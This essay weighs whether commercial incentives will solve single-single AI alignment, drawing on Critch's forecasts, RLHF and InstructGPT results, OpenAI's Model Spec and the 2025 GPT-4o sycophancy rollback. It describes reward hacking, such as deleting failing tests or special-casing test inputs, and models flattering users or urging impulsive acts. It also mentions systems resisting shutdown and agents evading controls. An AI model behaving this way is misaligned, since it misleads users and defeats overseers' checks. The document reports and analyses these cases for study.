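# Will commercial incentives solve single-single AI alignment by default?

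## The claim and the terms it uses

Single-single alignment is the problem of getting one artificial intelligence (AI) system to do what one person, or one organisation acting as a unit, wants. Companies that sell AI have a reason to work on this, because few customers will pay for a system that ignores what they ask. Some researchers and economists conclude that companies will solve the problem in the ordinary course of business, without new regulation or special effort by people who fear an AI catastrophe. Others argue that commercial incentives are weaker than this view assumes, or push partly in the wrong direction.

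Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the claim in September 2020 in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said that making an AI system do what a person wants is "not going to be neglected, because it's so profitable". He limited this to one person or institution and one AI system, and he expected the worst dangers to come from interactions among many systems with many owners. "Not neglected" is weaker than "solved", since a problem can attract a great deal of money and remain unsolved. But Critch also made the stronger claim, which needs an argument, that present-day commercial incentives would solve a lot of what people call alignment.

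### How developers train and shape a language model

Most of the AI products that people now argue about run on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The program has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over a body of writing and has it predict each token from the ones before. If the model assigns the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

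The result is a program that continues text the way such text usually continues. To do that well, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but the loss does not reward helping anybody. A freshly pretrained model may respond to a question with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

So the developer trains the model further, usually starting with examples of good answers. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The common version fits the scores to the rule that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A)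 − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 raters in 100 would pick it. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training otherwise tends to find odd text that the reward model overrates.

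Some rewards don't depend on a person's opinion. The developer can give the reward whenever code passes a set of tests or the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

A rating and a passed test are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what somebody wants. A good proxy agrees with the real aim most of the time. Where they disagree, training follows the proxy, because the algorithm receives nothing else. Suppose a developer rewards a model for making failing tests pass. The model can repair the faulty code, but it can also delete the failing test, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. All three earn full reward, but only the repair is useful to the customer. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a proxy without doing the intended task. Human ratings have the same weakness. If raters do not check the facts, they can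 score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, and training will then produce more confident answers.

### What "aligned" means, and with whom

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it is meant to serve. The term comes from economics, where researchers study how an employer or shareholder (the principal) can get good work out of an employee or manager (the agent) who has aims of their own. Economists take those aims as given and look for wages, bonuses and penalties that make the agent act well anyway. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit point out in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) that an AI developer has the more basic task of giving the agent goals in the first place.

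They divide the task into steps, and a system can go wrong at any of them. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, a man on his way to a party knows what he wants but doesn't convey it clearly. He tells his phone to "call Jon", and it calls his boss at eleven at night instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as Jonathan.

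Whether a wrong call like this makes the phone misaligned depends on the definition. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he calls a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. "Trying" need not imply an inner life. For Korinek and Balwit, an entity has goals whenever describing it by its goals is a useful way to predict what it will do next. A travel assistant that misreads a date and books the wrong flight is bad at its job but still intent aligned. It would not be intent aligned if it booked a worse flight because its training rewarded commissions, even if the customer never noticed.

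AI researcher Evan Hubinger calls a system impact aligned if it does not take actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The clumsy travel assistant fails this test in a small way, while a system with hostile aims would pass it for as long as it had no opportunity to act on them. The difference between aims and results matters for any argument from commercial incentives, because customers see a product's results and can only infer what it was trying to do.

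Both definitions leave room for dispute about whose wishes count. Korinek and Balwit note that Christiano's refers to a single operator, who may want something that harms other people, while Hubinger's "we" could mean the users or all of humanity. They propose the term "direct alignment" for a system that pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others, and "social alignment" for one whose goals are consistent with those of society at large, including everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction and so do not enter the buyer's or seller's decision.

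Two of their examples show that whether a failure is direct or social can depend on what the operator wanted. In both, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises sharply. In the first, Mark learns of this and carries on. The system has done what he wanted, so the failure is social. In the second, he is dismayed, because he had set too narrow a goal and never wanted this side effect, so it is a failure of direct alignment.

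The commercial claim is only about direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit observe that the creator of a system mainly wants it to pursue the outcomes he desires, and that social alignment may be an afterthought. A model that helps a swindler write persuasive letters, as asked, succeeds by the single-single standard. But failures of direct alignment can harm outsiders too. If a company tells an AI agent to test the company's network for weaknesses and the agent breaks into a stranger's network, the agent has disobeyed its principal and the stranger bears the damage.

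Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, though they acknowledge that these could be different parties. With language models, they usually are different. For example, one company trains the model, another builds a customer-service assistant on it, and a member of the public asks the assistant questions. The second company may want the assistant to recommend a more expensive tariff when the user wants the cheapest. Calling the problem "single-single" assumes that someone has already decided which of these parties the system serves.

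### One principal or several, one system or several

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he began using "single-single" and related terms in 2018, in a course on AI safety that he taught at Berkeley, because his students kept mixing up different scenarios. Critch and Krueger (2020) later set out the scheme in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report on research that might keep AI from causing human extinction. They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more systems. They classify cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, always putting the humans first.

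| Case | Who delegates to what | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person or unified institution, to one AI system | A chief executive gives a task to one assistant |
| Single/multi | One person or unified institution, to several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of systems for one objective |
| Multi/single | Several people or institutions, to one AI system | A committee drawn from several bodies directs one shared system |
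| Multi/multi | Several people or institutions, to several AI systems | Rival firms' trading programs act on the same stock market |

Critch and Krueger cite an accident of the kind described in the last row, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms drove a sudden and dramatic fall in American stock prices. Each algorithm may have done what its owner built it to do.

An institution counts as "single" if it is so well organised and unified that an AI system could treat it as one human. Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets that condition. They count a unit as a separate AI system if communication within it is fast and dense, and communication with other units is comparatively thin. A programming product that runs twenty copies of a model on one customer's code is therefore a borderline case, and it is closer to single/multi the less the copies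 communicate with each other.

Even in the simplest case, delegation involves more than obedience. A chief executive who delegates to an employee has to understand what he can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his building access if he starts to behave erratically. Critch and Krueger call these comprehension, instruction and control, and sort the research on AI delegation under the same headings.

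Critch and Krueger also doubt that the single/single case would stay single for long. Once a method lets one party delegate well to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Complete commercial success at single/single alignment could therefore lead quickly to the multi/multi case, which it would do nothing to solve.

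### "By default" and "solved"

People who say that alignment will happen by default can mean at least three things. The most optimistic claim is that ordinary techniques are enough, so developers can build aligned systems by labeling their data as carefully as they can and using existing models to help check new ones. A weaker claim is that even if these techniques fall short, market incentives will solve the problem, because companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will look for better methods. The weakest is that even if the market also falls short, conventional government policy, such as liability law, safety standards and audits, will be enough. Anyone who rejects all three claims thinks that alignment needs something out of the ordinary.

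The claim about commercial incentives is the market version, and different evidence counts against it than against related claims. If normal training leaves a fault in a model, that counts against the claim that ordinary techniques are enough, but not against the market version, so long as customers notice the fault and the developer then pays to remove it. A fault that persists because nobody loses money by it would count against the market version, as would one that a company knows about and ships anyway.

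Commercial incentives overlap with other influences on AI companies. A company that fears a lawsuit is responding to both commerce and law, so "by default" has to include existing law and exclude new regulation. Some people at AI companies work on alignment because they fear a catastrophe, and their results also improve the product. When a model gets better at following its user's wishes, it can therefore be hard to tell how much commercial incentives contributed.

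"Solved" can mean good enough for today's products or good enough for systems that could cause a catastrophe. A drafting assistant that misunderstands one request in two hundred may still be well worth its price, because the user can simply rephrase the request. With a system that could cause a catastrophe, a single failure might be too many, and nobody could try again afterwards. Critch and Krueger describe an extreme case, "prepotent AI", which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of humans could stop once it was deployed. They judged the AI of 2020 far too limited to threaten human existence.

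A solution in the weaker sense may not become one in the stronger sense. Critch and Krueger warn that safety methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Their example is the advice to switch a machine off when it malfunctions, which is sound for most machines but not when a country's food distribution depends on the system, or when the system can take steps to prevent the shutdown. Chatbots' improvement at following instructions is evidence that the market is solving alignment in the weaker sense. Concluding that it will solve alignment in the stronger sense requires the further assumption that the same methods, or successors produced by the same incentives, will keep working.

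### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the claim that commercial incentives will solve single-single alignment by default rests on these premises:

1. Buyers pay for AI that does what they intend.
2. Buyers or developers can tell whether it does.
3. Developers will hold a system back until it is good enough, even under competition.
4. Those who decide on release bear the cost of failure.
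5. The problem yields to the work that money buys, and yields in time.

The argument needs each premise. If buyers pay mainly for something other than a system that serves their intentions, such as amusement or flattery, competition will improve that instead. If they do want a system that serves their intentions but neither they nor the developer can recognise one, a company that spends heavily on alignment cannot show that its product is better than a good imitation. The developer's ability to recognise alignment also matters separately, because a developer has trouble training away a fault it cannot measure.

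A developer may know that its new system is unreliable and still release it, because a rival is about to release something similar and take the customers. The third premise is that this will not happen on a scale that matters. It supposes that every developer has a release threshold, a level of reliability below which it will not deploy a system, and that competition does not push this threshold down too far.

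A company's threshold depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a release would earn a developer 100 million dollars but carries a one per cent chance of an accident that does 50 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 500 million, so the release is bad for the world overall. But if the developer owns only 2 billion and can lose no more than that, its own expected loss is 20 million, and the release looks very profitable. The first three premises don't rule this out, because a developer can know the odds exactly and always keep to its threshold, yet have a threshold that allows too much risk.

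The fifth premise is about the problem itself, and no incentive can guarantee that it holds. Spain offered a reward in 1598 for a way to find longitude at sea, but a clock that could do it reliably did not appear until the 1760s, even though ships and cargoes were being lost for lack of one. Alignment also has a kind of deadline, because a method that arrived ten years after the systems it was needed for would be a scientific success but too late to help.

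Alignment could still be solved if one of the premises fails. The problem might turn out to be so easy that ordinary techniques are enough, governments might step in, or developers might take more care than their profits require. But then something other than commercial incentives would have solved the problem or been essential to solving it. The premises can also hold in part. All five are more plausible for a drafting assistant, whose mistakes are small and mostly inconvenience the person paying for it, than for a system that could do far more damage than its developer could repair. The five premises together are also less likely to be true than any one of them. A reader who gives each premise an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33%.

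## Why AI that does what it is told sells

Critch argues that buyers will pay for AI that does what they intend, and he starts with what a company has to get right before it can sell anything. He told the Future of Life Institute that research on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its surroundings change, was of no special use for preventing human extinction, because Uber, Google and Amazon were bound to do it anyway. A self-driving car trained only on dry roads will sooner or later encounter rain. It must either learn to cope or recognise that something is wrong and pull over, and a company whose cars did neither could not keep selling them for long.

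Critch reasons about alignment in the same way. Most of the world economy consists of firms selling to individual customers and companies, so a firm that finds something a customer would like has a reason to provide it. He counts the Netflix challenge, which began in 2006, as an alignment problem. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings ten per cent better than its own software. He traces the concept of alignment in AI research to a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, and says that nobody cites it because the idea is so obvious. Academics still neglected the problem for years, which he attributes to AI not yet making much money. Once it did, companies wanted to know how to make it useful to people, and that demand led to research.

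Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, also expects that once a company can build very powerful AI that does what its user wants, such systems will spread widely through the economy. He argues that selling the AI would bring the company money and information about how people use it, while keeping it back would look antisocial, and politicians would be happier if the company shared it.

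On this view, work that is both hard and unprofitable stays neglected. In 2020 Critch considered transparency, the ability to see how a system arrives at its outputs, a borderline case. No technology company was beating its competitors with better tools for looking inside its models, and none was advertising for "transparency engineers". But he expected that engineers' poor understanding of their own systems would eventually hold up new products, and that companies would then pay to improve that understanding.

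### A dangerous product drives away its users

A more general argument about unsafe technology supports Critch's. People would stop flying if the risk of dying in a crash outweighed the value of the trip, so those who still fly are better off on average despite the crashes. Unsafe aeroplanes therefore can't easily make the world much worse, so long as the passengers bear the risk and know roughly how large it is. The same goes for an AI assistant that deletes its user's files or writes to the wrong client. The worse it behaves, the fewer people want it, and the more its developer gains by fixing it. Such faults are largely engineering problems that everyone involved has some reason to solve, so they should not last, unless an early accident kills everyone who could solve them.

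The argument is weak for a laboratory virus that might escape, because most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to work on it. A technology that does great harm will stay in use only if it offers its users a lot, exposes them to little of the danger and other people to much more, and improves slowly. Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting these conditions. A government will run unusual risks for a weapon that might deter an invasion, particularly if its rival has one.

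During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and its policymakers knowingly accepted some risk of accidents in return for readiness. One bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want a safer system but could not supply one, and American bombers had carried nuclear weapons there despite its ban. The United States eventually came to rely on missiles and submarines instead. So the incentive to reduce the danger did work, but slowly, and several crashes came first.

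An AI assistant that drafts letters is much more like the aeroplane than the bomber. An AI system that could give a government or company a decisive lead over its rivals would be more like the bomber, and buyers might want it even if it were unreliable.

### Learning from comparisons

RLHF is the best historical evidence for the first premise, because it began as alignment research and became a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

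In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely, so somebody has to specify the reward. In a video game, the score will do. But nobody knows how to write a formula that calculates from a robot's sensor readings how well it has scrambled an egg, and a rough formula can lead to reward hacking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge the behaviour instead. A contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip and adding up the scores. Meanwhile, the program learned to earn high scores from the network, and the contractors kept judging clips of its latest attempts.

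On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm given the real score. A beginner rarely overtakes another car by chance and so rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

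The method also worked for tasks that had no score. In under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright each time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for the computing in an Atari experiment. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

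They also found that people have to keep judging throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the network learned only part of what people wanted, and the program learned to satisfy only that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies never ended.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, was good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. If a user asked what a list in a short piece of code was for, it might respond with four multiple-choice options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

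The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model on every pair of answers in each ranking, which is 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. Finally, they used the reward model's scores to train the model by reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

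Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the company's models, so the training followed what customers were asking for. Contractors labelled about 57% of the requests as open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classifying text or answering questions, the tasks that academic datasets favoured because a computer can mark them.

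The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose requests had played no part in the training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3's in 41%. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

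The small model's result matters to a company because a model with a hundredth of the parameters is far cheaper to run. The extra training took only about 65 units of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, where a unit is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models did more good than money spent on larger ones.

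The judges were contractors, though, not customers. They had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone, and two judges comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time. The experiment shows that RLHF produced answers people liked better, which is good evidence of demand, but it didn't measure sales.

The paper also shows how RLHF changed what customers were getting. An automatic classifier scored the models' outputs for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. When the prompt asked for respectful text, the largest model's average score fell from 0.233 before RLHF to 0.196 after it. When the prompt asked for biased text, the score rose from 0.285 to 0.400. With no such instruction, it hardly changed. Both changes were improvements by the single-single standard, because RLHF had made the model more obedient in each case, as one would expect from training that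 put helpfulness to the user first.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Ouyang and colleagues measured one in a model trained with RLHF, which did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. They worried that such losses would give people a reason to keep using the unaligned model.

Their remedy was to go on pretraining the model while they applied RLHF. In simplified form, the algorithm maximised the average of

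r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability the model assigned before this step began. The second term penalises drift from the earlier model. The third rewards the model for still predicting z, a passage of ordinary pretraining text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

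| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The remedy recovered most of the loss, but the score on DROP without worked examples in the prompt still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. Strengthening the second term instead did not restore the scores in tests on the smallest model, even with β at a hundred times its usual value.

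"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" argues that alignment techniques need a low tax because "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." RLHF was a favourable case for the market, because it made the product better at the tasks customers brought, and the losses fell mostly on tests that few customers cared about. Its success is weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a method that made systems more faithful to their principals but noticeably slower or less capable.

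### Critch's forecasts, four years before they fall due

In his November 2020 post, Critch scored ten research areas for neglect, from 0 to 10, and forecast each score for 2030. The scores, which he called entirely subjective, measure how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still score high. These are six of the ten areas.

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
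|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He expected companies to do most of what was needed in the top three areas. Side-effect minimisation, which aims to stop a system causing incidental damage while it pursues a task, also concerns single systems. But he expected it to stay partly neglected because the law does not adequately cover harms that arise from interactions between several parties. Computational social choice is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision.

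Preference learning means learning what people want in a form a machine can act on. Judged by effort, a neglect score of zero would already be about right in 2026, since every leading chatbot developer trains on human preferences and the advertising industry has depended on predicting them for much longer. On Critch's own measure, zero looks too low. InstructGPT hedged too much when asked simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected was partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility. Later models trained on ratings learned to flatter their users. Critch himself expected companies to use the field for "modeling human consumers just well enough to create products they want to use", which is less than understanding what those consumers intend.

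Robustness has improved about as the argument predicts. InstructGPT could already follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. By 2026, companies were selling agents that could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, in code the agents' developers had never seen. No one would buy such an agent if it worked only on familiar problems.

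Whether a score of 1 will be right by 2030 depends on how much robustness the world needs, and Critch's own arithmetic suggests that it needs a great deal. If AI systems carry out a million operations that could each have grave consequences, such as upgrading and deploying another AI system, one has to be about 99.99994% sure that each is safe to be even 55% sure that they all are. A software company can prosper with far less certainty. Critch asks how anyone could be that sure of an operation because it had been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting, when the setting keeps changing.

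Interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable to people, is the most informative of the three because in 2020 it was not yet profitable and Critch predicted that it would become so. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team is turning away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models that people are using, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

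Critch was right that interpretability would move from research into running a product. But a score of 2 would mean that the field had made most of the progress it needs, and it still has some way to go when a leading team has set aside its most ambitious goal and doesn't yet trust its tools as a main defence. The forecast could still come true in the four years that remain. The short horizon also shows how a need for results can steer attention towards tools that help within 18 months, whether or not they would matter most for much more capable systems.

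### What a cautious business wants to buy

A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has more to lose from a mistake than a member of the public who gets a bad answer and can ask again. The company should therefore be willing to pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions.

Microsoft, which sells mainly to businesses, seems to think customers will buy AI that does what it is told. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Microsoft is in effect offering to accept an alignment tax, since an agent that follows the second rule will sometimes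 fail at jobs that a competitor without that rule would have finished. Microsoft presumably thinks enough customers would tolerate the unfinished jobs.

Microsoft has given up little so far by making this offer. The company had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The real test will come when customers choose a model that finishes more tasks over one built to these rules.

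Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument the following month, which The Next Web covered in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026). An insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, will damage the organisation. Nadella argued that a company should treat an advanced model like any other powerful insider, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

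This is evidence that a large supplier takes its customers' worries about control seriously. But it also points to a second way of meeting the demand, which is to limit the damage a misaligned agent can do without making it any better aligned. A company can do this with permissions, logs and a stop button, much as a bank counts the money, limits what each cashier can withdraw and keeps records rather than relying on perfectly honest cashiers. If the controls are cheap and work well, buyers may pay for them instead of for better alignment. That would be sensible for the buyer, at least while the agents are not capable enough to get past the controls.

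### Who did the early work

The obvious objection to using RLHF as evidence that commercial incentives produce alignment is that people worried about catastrophic AI did much of the early work on it. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues gave concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems as one reason for their research, and cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could end in disaster. Two of its leading authors, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, also worked on InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues described the project as part of a programme to find alignment methods that would still work for future AI systems, and called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman ones. They contrasted their work with ordinary commercial practice, in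 which companies commonly trained models further on human data before release, but did so to improve performance on their own use cases and not to align a general-purpose model.

If these researchers had gone into other fields, companies might have had the same incentive to align their models but no good method for doing it. If that's right, RLHF is evidence of how companies use an alignment method once they have been given one, not of whether they would have developed one without these researchers.

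One reply is that companies without this motive took up RLHF quickly once they saw it work. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, in November 2022. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, but by July 2023 Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons for a chat version of its Llama 2 model and released it. Alibaba used RLHF in its Qwen chat models the same year. These companies spent money on aligning models with users because users wanted the result. The reply seems sufficient as evidence of demand, which is all the first premise concerns.

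Showing that the market would have invented RLHF is harder, but there are signs that it would not have had to wait very long. Researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, often for practical reasons. Pilarski and colleagues (2011), for example, had used human feedback to train the controller of a prosthetic limb. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks, and any university department could have afforded their experiments. Critch thinks that interest in learning rewards from people grew mainly because interest in reinforcement learning did, and that if a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning for the new method would soon follow.

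The InstructGPT experiments also give a rough idea of what companies would have had in the meantime. Other researchers had already assembled FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks with written instructions, and found that training on such collections helped models with tasks they had not seen before. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, it followed customers' instructions better, but only about as well as the original GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. So without the Alignment team, companies would still have had models that followed instructions, but noticeably less well. Product teams would have had strong reasons to close the gap, since they saw customers' requests and had competitors to beat.

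The same doubt applies to Critch's other examples. Critch says that robustness in reinforcement learning had become less neglected by 2020 partly because the field of AI safety had grown. Anthropic's monitors are the best sign that interpretability has become useful in practice, and the company was founded by people who took catastrophic risk seriously, including Dario Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper. In each case customers or product teams had a use for the work, but people with other motives had often begun it before there was much money in it. For RLHF, the earlier research and the low cost of the experiments suggest that these people brought the method forward by a few years rather than decades.

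## When what sells differs from what the user intends

The demand for models trained with RLHF shows that people will pay for answers they like. That is a weaker claim than the first premise of the commercial argument, which is that buyers pay for AI that does what they intend. Companies can't observe intentions, but they can count clicks, messages, thumbs-up ratings, purchases and renewals, and then train and select their models to raise those numbers, each of which is only a proxy for what customers want.

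Suppose a student subscribes to a chatbot in October to help her pass a chemistry exam in June. Most evenings, she gives a better rating to a chatbot that writes out her homework than to one that makes her work through it. She renews every month, and the company's figures look excellent until the exam. If she fails, she may cancel and warn her friends, and the company would lose business. But by then it will have collected eight months of ratings favouring the version that did her homework.

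### Whose wishes count, and which of them

One question is whether the model should serve the student's immediate preference for a finished worksheet or the preference she would have on reflection, to understand chemistry. Another, in many products, is whether it should serve her, the business that built the product or the company that trained the model. OpenAI answers both questions in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It introduced the latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

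OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the parties in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the ranking essentially unchanged. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at the top level. Users can explicitly switch off some lower-level principles, and hints from the context can override the weakest defaults.

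This order roughly matches who pays OpenAI. In the earlier case of the customer-service assistant and the expensive tariff, the paying customer is the business that built the assistant, not the user. Under the chain of command, that business can restrict the assistant to its own tariffs, and the user cannot lift the restriction. The first premise can therefore hold for the deploying business but not for the user.

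OpenAI tries to avoid two mistakes in weighing users' immediate wishes against their reflective ones. The first is building a model that seeks immediate approval, which will fail people when they most need help. The second is building a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which substitutes its judgement for theirs. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It also should not slant its answers towards what it thinks a user would like to hear, although a user may ask for a particular perspective.

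This is a sensible description of what most customers would want from an assistant. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully behave this way. This is partly because a company can measure immediate approval with a button, but nobody has a comparably simple way to measure what a person would endorse on reflection.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model, one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, explains how the update came to be released.

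OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, and others reflect whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of fresh data and the memory feature, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

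A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.81. If it has three tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.78, and training will make flattery more common across millions of conversations.

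Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the test results and user data, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

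OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

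One reading is that the market worked. OpenAI spotted a fault within three days and reversed an update it had invested in, withdrawing a defective product faster than most industries do. It explained itself in public and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

The other reading is that the market signal caused the fault. Thumbs-up ratings measure what customers like, and an A/B test is a small trial of whether a product will succeed. Both favoured the sycophantic model, and the only warning before release came from experts' qualitative impressions. The risk was already known. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 Anthropic research which found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour well-written flattery over a more accurate answer.

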